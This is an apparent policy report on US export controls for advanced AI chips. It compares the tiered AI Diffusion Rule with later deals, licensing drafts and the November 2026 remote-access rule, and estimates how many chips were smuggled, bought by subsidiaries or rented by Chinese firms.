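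Supporters of the tiers reply that efficiency gains also help whoever has more chips. If a new method doubles what each chip can achieve, a company with a million chips can still do twenty times as much as one with 50,000. Rhodium largely agreed, writing that DeepSeek's innovations "do not invalidate the case for large-scale AI compute", since leading developers had always used better methods to build more powerful models, without cutting their spending on chips. Reasoning models also need more compute for each answer. When new users rushed to DeepSeek's app in January 2025, the company did not have enough chips to serve them all, and the app's growth soon stalled.

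This reply works if the aim is to keep the United States ahead, but less well if the aim is to keep a dangerous capability away from certain countries altogether. Suppose better methods made it possible to match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using a third of the compute. A country that put its whole cap into one cluster could then train such a model in about 19 days instead of 58. It could also take the full 58 days and use only about 17,000 H100s. The leaders would have better models by then, but many more countries could reach the capability that worried BIS. A fixed cap therefore becomes less protective each year, even if it still keeps those countries behind the leaders.

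Imitation weakens the reply further. Rhodium observed that OpenAI's advantage from o1 had been brief, and doubted that developers could keep recovering the cost of enormous training runs if others could match the results within months and release them for free. Cluster size might then still determine who builds a capability first, without keeping it from others for long. The twelve-month lag that BIS built into the limit for national validated users would matter little if published models were only four months behind. Barath Harithas of CSIS thought the rule would encourage publication. Because the control on weights exempted published models, middle-tier countries had a reason to favor them, and China published more of them than any other country.

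The critics at Oracle and ITIF relied on a different technical claim, that many weak chips can do the work of a few strong ones. Glueck called this "Mario's Law", after the video game, because graphics chips began in gaming. On paper, 150,000 chips with a third of an H100's performance match 50,000 H100s. A buyer who was denied American chips could get the same computing power by buying a larger number of weaker Chinese chips, if Chinese factories could make enough and the buyer could power and connect them all.

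This claim conflicts with the popular lesson of DeepSeek because it assumes, as BIS's caps did, that total computing power is what matters. It supports the argument about lost sales by making Chinese chips a more plausible substitute, but it gives no reason to think that compute has stopped mattering. Glueck himself called DeepSeek's model "far more evolutionary than revolutionary" and still wanted to keep American chips from China.

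ITIF also objected that compute is a poor measure of a model's danger. It argued that a small model trained for a harmful purpose could be riskier than a large one trained to write advertisements, so regulators should test what models can do. Such tests would help officials decide how to treat a finished model, but not whether to approve a shipment of chips, because export officials must decide that before the buyer has trained anything.

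Rhodium's criticism was broader and more cautious than Oracle's. It examined five assumptions behind American policy: that controls would hold back Chinese chipmaking, that Chinese AI companies would stay largely in their home market, that American developers could protect their investments from imitators, that other countries would come to depend on American technology, and that AI's demand for electricity would grow exponentially. It found reasons to believe and to doubt each one. The electricity assumption matters to the rule because training a frontier model takes a great deal of power in one place, while companies can spread the work of running finished models over many smaller sites. If running models became the main use of chips, limits designed around giant training clusters would miss much of the computing that mattered. Country caps would still apply, since they covered all advanced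 chips, but they would mostly restrict ordinary commercial use.

The technical objection succeeds only if extra compute brings little advantage, or an advantage too brief to justify the controls. Either would count against any set of tiers, and against the controls on China too. It would also weaken the argument about lost sales. If large clusters do not confer power, a country that buys them from Huawei costs American companies sales but does little harm to American security.

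### What the critics would have kept

Nvidia came closest to wanting no controls on third countries. Its vice president of government affairs, Ned Finkle, wrote in a company statement that the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and would restrict technology already found in gaming computers. The second complaint was overstated, because the rule allowed small orders without a license. Finkle proposed no other way to stop diversion. He praised the first Trump administration's approach, which predated the AI chip controls of 2022, but did not explicitly call for abolishing those controls. Brookings also named no replacement, asking only that the new administration shelve the rule and begin with a "clean slate".

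Oracle and ITIF wanted narrower controls. Glueck wrote that American industry "does not oppose greater export controls", and he accepted limits on using AI abroad to design weapons of mass destruction and on developing frontier models there. He thought officials should identify the few very large data centers, find out who controlled them and who their customers were, and leave the rest alone. He argued that chips in an American company's cloud were no threat, because the company always knew where they were. This is a good response to concerns about smuggling but only a partial response to concerns about remote access.

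ITIF likewise proposed controlling frontier clusters, which it put at 100,000 to 400,000 chips, big enough in some cases to show up in satellite images. That threshold would have been much more permissive than the caps. A government could have built a cluster of 90,000 H100s without being subject to any control, and used it to perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over a month.

The Trump Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it was abandoning the rule because it would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged diplomatic relations. The department did not claim that compute had become less important. On the same day, BIS warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips and about letting Chinese developers train models on American chips, and published advice on detecting diversion. The law firm O'Melveny pointed out in *Trump Administration Modifies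 Direction of Regulating AI Chips* (2025) that the license requirements of 2022 and 2023 stayed in force, including those for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

BIS's November 2026 rule confirmed that the Commerce Department had rejected worldwide caps but not controls on third countries. The rule required licenses for chip exports to five more countries but exempted shipments to American-owned companies there if exporters reported them. American cloud companies thus got much of the freedom Oracle had asked for, while their local competitors had to apply for licenses.

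## The case for deals, size-based licensing and short country lists

The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and promised a simpler replacement. In the meantime, officials tried other ways of deciding who could buy advanced American chips. They made deals with individual governments, beginning in the Persian Gulf, and set up a program to help American companies sell AI abroad. They also drafted, then withdrew, a worldwide system that placed stricter conditions on larger orders. The replacement, issued in November 2026, combined a short list of countries that need licenses with a control on renting chips to Chinese companies. As far as officials or the press have described them, none of these designs put a fixed cap on what a country could buy.

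### Chips for investment and security promises

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have needed licenses for advanced American chips since 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its China controls to the Gulf. Both have the money to build very large data centers, and the Trump administration offered them chips in return for promises. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a critical study from Shanghai, the UAE accepted American security conditions, including removing Huawei equipment. It also pledged to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized exports to two companies in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, up to the equivalent of 35,000 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's.

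In such a deal, the governments first settle the terms, and BIS then licenses a stated quantity of chips for named buyers. A buyer that wants more chips later has to apply again, and officials can check whether the host government has kept its promises before they approve the request.

The argument that deals give Washington more leverage than tiers rests mostly on keeping its minimum terms secret. The AI Diffusion Rule publicly set out terms under which 18 allies would have received unlimited chips and given little in return, while a middle-tier government could have earned at most a doubled cap. In private negotiations, officials can ask a rich government for investment and a poorer one for stricter customs checks without revealing the least they would have accepted from either. Carnegie, which wanted to keep the tiers, accepted this reasoning when it advised against publishing the exact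 requirements for moving up a tier.

But the leverage comes from the license requirement. Once BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, sellers needed no license to ship to most of the world. Durán, in *US drafts rules requiring American approval for all AI chip exports worldwide*, put the number of countries under chip curbs in early 2026 at around 40. The administration could bargain with the United Arab Emirates because the 2023 controls were still in force there, but it had no such leverage over India. Deals are therefore a way of running a licensing system, and someone still has to decide which countries the system covers.

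It's also unclear how much the Gulf terms improved security. Officials can inspect a data center for Huawei equipment, but an investment in a Texas power plant, for example, doesn't show them who is using the chips in Abu Dhabi. The UAE's investment pledge comes to $140 billion a year, more than a fifth of its annual economic output, so there is also reason to doubt that the full sum will arrive. If American officials value the money, they may be slower to refuse chips to a government that invests but polices its data centers badly.

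### The American AI Exports Program

The administration offers help with the cost to countries that, unlike the Gulf governments, can't pay for what they want. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program to spread American AI and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from adversaries. That October, the Commerce Department set out the program's design in a Federal Register notice that drew 238 comments.

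Companies apply in consortia, each offering a "full-stack" package of chips, data-center hardware, cloud services, data systems, AI models, security measures, and applications for uses such as farming or health care. A proposal must name the target countries or regions, explain who will build, own and operate the data centers, and list the federal help the consortium wants. The commerce secretary chooses among the proposals in consultation with the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. The winners get priority access to federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance.

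In March 2026 the department announced that it would take proposals for 90 days from 1 April. Fudan University describes two kinds of consortium. A "pre-set" consortium covers the entire stack and has a standing offer for any approved buyer. Companies form an "on-demand" one for a single opportunity and supply only the parts the customer needs, so smaller firms can take part.

The reasoning behind the program resembles Harithas's argument about lock-in. Fudan University attributes this view to officials such as David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who wanted more foreign developers writing programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for its chips. Those on Sacks's side argue that the United States gains influence by selling and gives some of it up by imposing a cap.

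Every proposed package must comply with the export controls, so a consortium selling to a country with a license requirement still needs a license. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*, reported an administration plan to give that title to more than two dozen American companies to help them sell abroad. The benefits could include faster approval of chip export licenses, according to Wright (2026), in *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China’s Remote Access to American AI Chips*.

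This provides weaker leverage than the Gulf deals do. A cheap loan matters to a government that is short of money and comparing an American offer with a Chinese one, but it matters very little to Saudi Arabia. And because the companies propose the target countries, the program will tend to follow commercial demand, which may not be where American officials most want influence. In its October notice, the Commerce Department also asked whether it should create a "trusted partner" status for foreign countries or companies, and what benefits that status should carry. Granting it to countries would create a top tier through trade promotion.

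### Licensing by the size of the order

On 5 March 2026 Bloomberg reported that BIS had drafted a rule under which almost every export of advanced AI chips, to any country, would need American approval. How hard that approval was to get would depend on how many chips the buyer wanted.

Bloomberg described the steps in terms of Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip. As Durán summarizes them, orders of up to 1,000 chips would go through a fairly simple review. Companies building anything larger would need clearance before applying for a license, and might have to disclose their business models or let American officials visit. Once a single company owned more than 200,000 chips in one country, the host government would have to take part. The United States would approve such a cluster only for allies that made strict security commitments and "matching" investments in American AI. The draft did not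 specify how much investment would count as a match.

Reuters, which had seen a document, gave a somewhat different account, according to TrendForce's summary of both reports, *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026). Even orders below 1,000 chips might need a license. To qualify for an exemption, the chipmaker would have to monitor its chips after export, and the buyer would have to run software that kept them from being linked into a large cluster. Governments might have to give assurances for orders of up to 100,000 chips, and orders near 200,000 would bring inspections. An Indian company could have bought 50,000 GB300s without any promise from its government under the terms Bloomberg reported, but under those Reuters reported, its government might have had to negotiate first.

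Size-based licensing rests on the principle that danger depends on scale. A hospital with 500 chips is no more of a threat in Jakarta than in Berlin, and a cluster of 300,000 chips deserves attention in either place. Grading orders by size avoids giving 140 countries second-class status. It also keeps the worldwide licensing requirement that supporters of the AI Diffusion Rule wanted as a defense against smuggling.

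Comparing the draft with the 2025 limits requires converting GB300s to H100-equivalents. By Harithas's figures, one GB300 counts as about 3.8 H100s. That ratio uses each chip's best score, and the GB300's lead is smaller on the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The table uses Bloomberg's version of the steps.

| H100-equivalents | AI Diffusion Rule, chips in a middle-tier country | March 2026 draft, chips in any country it covered |
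|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,700 | No license, only a certificate | Simple review |
| 1,700 to 3,800 | License, counted against the country cap | Simple review |
| 3,800 to 50,000 | License, counted against the country cap | Clearance in advance, then a license |
| 50,000 to 320,000 | Validated status, or a raised cap up to 100,000 | Clearance in advance, then a license |
| 320,000 to 760,000 | Universal validated status only | Clearance in advance, then a license |
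| Above 760,000 | Universal validated status only | Allies only, with security commitments and matching investment |

The draft was mostly more generous to the middle tier than the AI Diffusion Rule was. Its highest step, about 760,000 H100-equivalents, was fifteen times the rule's standard country cap and more than twice what a national validated user could have held in 2027. One company's purchases also would not have used up another's allowance. The draft was stricter for the top tier. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a German company buy any number of chips without a license, but under the draft the company would have needed clearance to buy more than 1,000 GB300s.

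The steps were also far apart. A cluster of 1,000 GB300s would need more than two years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the old threshold for controlling model weights, so the simple review carried little risk as long as buyers were who they said they were. A cluster of just under 200,000 could do it within a week. The control of clusters between those sizes would have depended on how well officials judged the applicants. Buyers can also split orders. Fourteen front companies with 1,000 GB300s each would together have had more computing power than the 2025 cap allowed a whole country, which may be why the drafters wanted software to stop buyers from combining small batches.

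Counting by company and by country also let a large project avoid the highest step by spreading across several countries. TrendForce mentions Nscale, a British firm that planned to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 chips at four sites in the United States and Europe. A project of that size would probably never have reached the highest step in any of the countries involved.

Some people who favored strong controls disliked the draft. Saif Khan, a national security official under President Biden who had moved to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, agreed that it could help keep chips from the wrong hands. But he objected to its breadth and suspected that the administration wanted it as "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security", as Fudan University quotes him. The investment condition supports his suspicion, because investment in American data centers, unlike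 security commitments from the host, doesn't make a large cluster abroad safer.

Shares in Nvidia and its rival AMD fell by around 2 percent on news of the draft. An unnamed White House official told Axios that it "does not reflect what President Trump has said on export controls", and another called it "a very, very early set of ideas". Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that on 13 March, about a week after the draft became public, the Office of Management and Budget, which coordinates the review of new regulations, updated its website to show that the administration had withdrawn the rule. An official again described any discussions as preliminary, but BIS had already sent the draft to other agencies for formal review. The withdrawal doesn't show whether size-based licensing would have worked.

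### Five named countries

The November 2026 rule takes nearly the opposite approach. Most countries need no license at all, and BIS names those that do.

The list includes the countries covered by the older requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, among them the Gulf states. The AI Diffusion Rule had replaced those requirements on paper with a worldwide one, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the new rule restores them. BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that chips sent there would go on to China. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

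Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the license requirement for the five countries, provided that monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The requirement therefore depends partly on ownership, so a Malaysian operator in Johor needs a license for a rack of GB300s that an American operator nearby could get without one. Officials evidently think an American company will know where its chips are and will answer to American courts if it loses them.

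A short list appeals to people who want controls in proportion to evidence. Officials act where they think chips are being diverted and leave Poland, India and Kenya alone. The list also gives the United States leverage over countries that are not on it, because a government that wants to stay off has a reason to investigate smugglers. BIS reinforced this threat by saying countries that tolerate evasion could face new license requirements and also import restrictions, which would put their other trade with the United States at risk.

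Its weakness, as Carnegie pointed out in 2025, is that a smuggler can move to a country that isn't listed. The secretary can respond by adding countries to the list, but this is slow because officials first have to notice the new route.

The rule had large effects before BIS had much time to decide applications. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026), a newsletter from the research firm SemiAnalysis, cites a Korean report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, had reportedly told customers there that they could not ship existing orders, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold. A license requirement is supposed to let honest buyers through, but in its first two weeks this one seems to have acted more like a ban. Suppliers may become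 less cautious once they see how BIS handles applications.

In the rule, BIS writes "SI", for "Super Intelligence", wherever earlier rules had "AI", because Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, changed the government's term. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an ordinary AI chip, and an "advanced SI model" need not be superintelligent.

In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. Wright reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of being too lenient about chips reaching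 China, and that Lutnick had feared escalating the trade war. Yet under the rule, Lutnick's department decides the license applications and Lutnick decides which countries join the list.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent

The other half of the rule applies in every country. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that selling computing time was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore legally rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

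BIS has mostly kept the 2009 position and controlled the chips instead. Anyone who ships advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that gives companies from the embargoed countries or Macau more than 12 million TPP of computing power. At 15,800 TPP per H100, that is about 760 H100s, or 200 GB300s. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so the rule also covers a Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary. BIS decides applications case by case, without a presumption of denial.

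Several provisions close off the obvious ways around this. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by giving a customer 700 H100s at each of five linked sites. A data center that takes on Chinese customers after its chips have arrived needs a license at that point. Operators that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". American companies are not exempt from this part of the rule, even in the five listed countries.

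The threshold is low. At the rates used earlier, 760 H100s would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration's new control is also considerably stricter on remote access than the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration had called overreaching. That rule restricted remote access mainly for training the most advanced models, whereas the new control also covers companies that rent chips to run models for their customers.

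One large exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos a user sees. BIS says these do not pose the same threat. But a customer can switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model, so the operator has to know what the customer is running. Nanos and colleagues point out another gap. Chinese companies may still build data centers inside the United States and use them from abroad, and because no chip leaves the country, there is no export to license.

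The policy is also hard to reconcile with BIS's decision in January 2026 to consider licenses for selling some powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China itself. The conditions include outside testing, a limit on the share of sales and a ban on military use. A Chinese company may therefore be able to buy an H200 with a license, while an operator in Thailand needs a license to rent it the same chip. The two policies are consistent only if officials use both kinds of license to limit the total computing power Chinese companies get, and not just which chips they use.

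### Are these tiers under another name?

When the March draft leaked, the Commerce Department confirmed that it was considering new rules but said they would not resemble the Biden administration's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework. The November rule formally repealed that framework. In August 2026, however, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* called the coming rule a "cut-down AI diffusion rule" in its headline.

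If a tier is a group of countries that face the same published conditions, the November rule has tiers. Embargoed countries are at the bottom, as they were in 2025. Above them are the countries where buyers need a license, now including the five. The remaining countries form a very large group with no license requirement. The AI Diffusion Rule put countries in the middle tier by default and promoted only those BIS trusted enough, whereas the November rule lets a country buy freely unless BIS distrusts it enough to put it on the list. India and Poland gain a great deal from this change, while Brazil gains only the absence of a cap.

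The March draft was closer to what the administration said it wanted, at least in how it treated countries. It sorted orders rather than countries, except at the highest step, where only allies could qualify. Yet officials disowned it as out of line with the president's policy, and the design they adopted ranks countries by name. They seem to have objected to the Biden framework less because it ranked countries than because it required licenses for friendly countries and capped American sales.

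Much of the old rule's legal reach also survives. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so chips made in Taiwan remain under American law wherever they go. But BIS dropped the control on model weights, so a company can train a frontier model in the United States and store it in a country on the list. The secretary can add countries one at a time, so the difference between a short list and a middle tier could shrink. If smuggling moves to the Philippines and then to Mexico, and officials add each country to the list, more of the world will need licenses again.

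## Would worldwide caps have stopped chips from reaching China?

Chinese companies have got around American chip controls in three main ways. Smugglers buy chips in a third country and move them into China. Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy chips in their own names and run them abroad. Other companies rent time on chips, a practice that was mostly legal until November 2026. The caps in the AI Diffusion Rule limited how many chips could enter a country, so they would have done more against smuggling than against subsidiaries or renting.

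### How researchers estimate smuggling

The number of chips smuggled into China is known only from estimates. The most detailed is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which covers chips physically moved into the country by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of all the AI compute in China. Epoch AI was 90 percent confident that the true number lay between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

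Its researchers estimated smuggling from both the export side and the receiving side. For the export side, they listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described in 2024 and 2025, leaving out shipments known to have failed. These cases involved about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. They then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which was a much larger adjustment. They guessed that about 25 percent of diversion is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for a range of 10 to 80 percent. At 25 percent, each chip in a genuine known case represents four smuggled chips. This method gave a median of about 530,000.

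On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell. Reporters in 2024 had found 70 to 100 sellers of banned chips. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate was about 700,000 chips. The researchers ran both calculations many times with random values for each unknown and combined the results, giving more weight to the export side. The two medians are close, but each estimate has a range that spans roughly a factor of ten, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

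Smuggling seems to have grown quickly. Epoch AI's median estimates are that about 159,000 H100-equivalents reached China in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) had earlier given a median estimate of around 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Counted in chips rather than H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's estimate for that year was 169,000. The two estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI borrowed much of its dealer model from CNAS.

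As a separate check, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records. Chinese customs counted $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs counted only $0.6 billion leaving for China. The Chinese records are plausibly more complete, because selling banned American chips is legal in China and importers there have less reason to lie. If the missing $3.2 billion of servers resembled those in the largest known smuggling case, they held about 180,000 H100-equivalents. But some of the gap may not be smuggled chips, because many servers contain no AI chips and customs offices often record the same trade differently. For example, one may record where goods were made and the other where they were last shipped from.

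### The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases

Two cases account for nearly 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker.

In the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that the three had a Southeast Asian company order servers as though for its own use. A shipping firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands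 of dummy servers to deceive Super Micro's own compliance staff. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies before a Commerce Department inspection.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals" for getting around its checks.

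Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or with lawful buyers, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Bloomberg later found that Megaspeed had imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after the sales stopped, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026).

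On 8 December 2026 prosecutors connected the two cases when they charged Shuwei Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company, with financing servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranging the servers' shipment to China. They allege that Shao conspired with Liaw and Chang in the same $2.5 billion scheme, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Epoch AI had counted the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases separately because they seemed to involve different companies and suppliers. If prosecutors are right, Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice.

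Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful. In December 2025, it said that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia had inspected it over six months and found no violations. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Nvidia called the allegations "thoroughly investigated and debunked" and that Singapore is investigating Megaspeed for suspected corporate fraud. A week before the December charges, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that he had seen no evidence of diversion.

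### What the caps would have added against smugglers

The AI Diffusion Rule's small-order exception had a yearly allowance of about 1,700 H100-equivalents per company. Smugglers using only this exception would have needed 389 apparently unrelated shell companies to buy 660,000 H100-equivalents in one year, or 195 to buy them over two years. The table also shows how many shell companies they would have needed under Carnegie's proposal to cut the allowance to 300.

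| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Yearly allowances needed at 1,700 | Yearly allowances needed at 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end, through 2025 | 290,000 | 171 | 967 |
| Median, through 2025 | 660,000 | 389 | 2,200 |
| High end, through 2025 | 1.6 million | 942 | 5,334 |
| Median for 2025 alone | 480,000 | 283 | 1,600 |

Running a few hundred shell companies would have taken a lot of work, but the profits could have justified it. Epoch AI reports that smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A full allowance of H100s cost about $40 million, so each company could have made $20 million to $40 million a year before expenses. The sellers that CNAS studied already used overseas shell companies and relabeled shipments as tea or toys. But BIS would have had a certificate from each buyer, and 283 new firms all buying just under the limit would have looked odd to anyone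 who compared them. Under Carnegie's lower limit, the smugglers would have needed more than five times as many companies, and each would have earned far less.

The country cap would not have restricted these shell companies, because purchases under the small-order exception did not count toward it. It would have mattered for large orders. CNAS thought smugglers also set up real cloud companies as fronts, bought chips in bulk and sent some on to China. The two biggest known cases fit that description fairly well.

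The Super Micro defendants allegedly lied about who would use the servers. But a country cap depends only on how much is sold to buyers in each country, and Super Micro presumably knew how many servers it was selling to a company in Southeast Asia. By Epoch AI's conversion, the purchases came to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times the standard three-year cap and well above the doubled one. Even an official who believed every false document would have had to refuse most of the orders. The front company could have escaped the cap only by becoming a validated end user, which required much closer checks.

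Smugglers could have split their orders among countries. With each country capped at 50,000 H100-equivalents, they would have needed the entire caps of ten countries to get 480,000 through licensed sales. The caps of all 140 or so middle-tier countries add up to about 7 million, more than ten times Epoch AI's median estimate, so the total left plenty of room for smuggling. But the known large smuggling cases were concentrated in Southeast Asia. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia would have had a combined 200,000 over three years, and honest buyers would have taken much of that.

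The rule also came too late to affect any chips smuggled in 2024, and exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025. The $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China that spring would have left before or around that date. Anthropic had warned in April that Chinese firms were stockpiling ahead of the deadline, which might explain why so many servers went then. The license requirement that the Commerce Department imposed in April on the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had been selling legally in China, may also have contributed, because it gave Chinese buyers more reason to look for smuggled chips.

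### Chips bought by Chinese companies' subsidiaries

A Chinese company can obtain chips without smuggling if its subsidiary in Singapore can buy them there and keep them outside China. Epoch AI's estimate does not include such chips. BIS had required a license for these sales since November 2023 because the buyer's parent company is Chinese, but when it decided to stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, companies were left unsure whether the requirement still applied.

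The confusion stemmed from a January 2025 rule in which BIS both made the license requirement worldwide and, as Tech Times explains, moved the duty to license certain chips from one section of the regulations to another. In May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it neither removed the text nor formally restored the old version. Compliance staff at distributors and server makers then had to decide whether BIS had suspended only the worldwide requirement or also the parent-company requirement, which the same rule had reorganized.

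Some companies apparently sold chips under the interpretation of the rules that suited them better. On 29 May 2026, an anonymous paper warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS published guidance stating that "companies must continue to obtain an export license" for buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country.

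The word "continue" reflects BIS's position that the requirement had never lapsed. A spokesperson told Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters that BIS was clarifying requirements "in place since 2023". Some Trump administration officials feared that Chinese companies had been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips legally, according to The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*. Nvidia told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for it, because the Commerce Department had separately sent it a letter requiring licenses. A letter to Nvidia would not by itself bind other companies that sell servers containing its chips.

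Nobody has published a proper estimate of how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought. An unnamed industry source told Reuters the number was in the hundreds of thousands, and Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought the purchases had "very likely" been large. If the source is right, subsidiaries may have acquired chips on a scale comparable to smuggling in 2025, but the figure is one person's guess and covers purchases whose legality BIS and other officials disputed. The guidance also let data centers keep running the chips they already had. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute that favors strict controls, argued that officials should start revoking access to those chips.

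Enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule would have prevented this uncertainty, but the caps would not have been the reason. BIS would have presumed denial of a license for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia even if none of Malaysia's cap had been used. It could also have published the same guidance in May 2025, on the day it stopped enforcing the rule. A subsidiary that hid its Chinese parent was a front company, and BIS had to detect it like any other.

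### Chips that Chinese companies rented

Export officials can stop a chip when somebody ships it. If a Malaysian company buys chips for a data center in Johor and rents them to a Chinese company, the shipment has an approved buyer and destination, and the chips stay there. The Chinese company sends data and gets back answers or a trained model. The rental was not an export and usually needed no license.

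The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, used Nvidia chips in local data centers to build AI models, and planned to bring the models home (summarized in Fortune, 2025). The Malaysian government said it was looking into it. The Chinese company had trained models this way before, through a subsidiary registered in Singapore, according to Tom's Hardware.

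The scale of renting is even less certain than that of smuggling. The best evidence comes from Megaspeed's internal records for 2024 and 2025, in which Reuters found contracts and related transactions worth $13.3 billion. One of the main counterparties was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Apex had agreements for computing capacity through 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). One record was of an order for 440 Blackwell systems at $1.52 billion, or about $3.45 million each, which is close to the price of a rack with 72 chips. If the systems were such racks, the order was for about 31,700 chips, or roughly 70,000 to 120,000 H100-equivalents depending on the Blackwell model.

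The $13.3 billion includes deposits and loans as well as hardware orders, so it may count the same business more than once and does not measure the chips rented to China. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026) notes that the records do not establish who the final users were, whether Chinese companies had remote access or whether any hardware went to China. In late November 2026 the US government put Apex and Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. Alibaba disputed the decision and said Apex had never broken American export rules.

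Caps would have restricted renting indirectly, by reducing the number of chips available to rent. The 440-system order alone could have exceeded Malaysia's standard cap, so an operator like Megaspeed would have had to become a validated end user or stay much smaller. But validated operators could have built well beyond the cap, and the AI Diffusion Rule's limits on renting to Chinese customers applied mainly to training frontier models. Alibaba could still have rented chips, from an American company if necessary, to run its existing models or train smaller ones.

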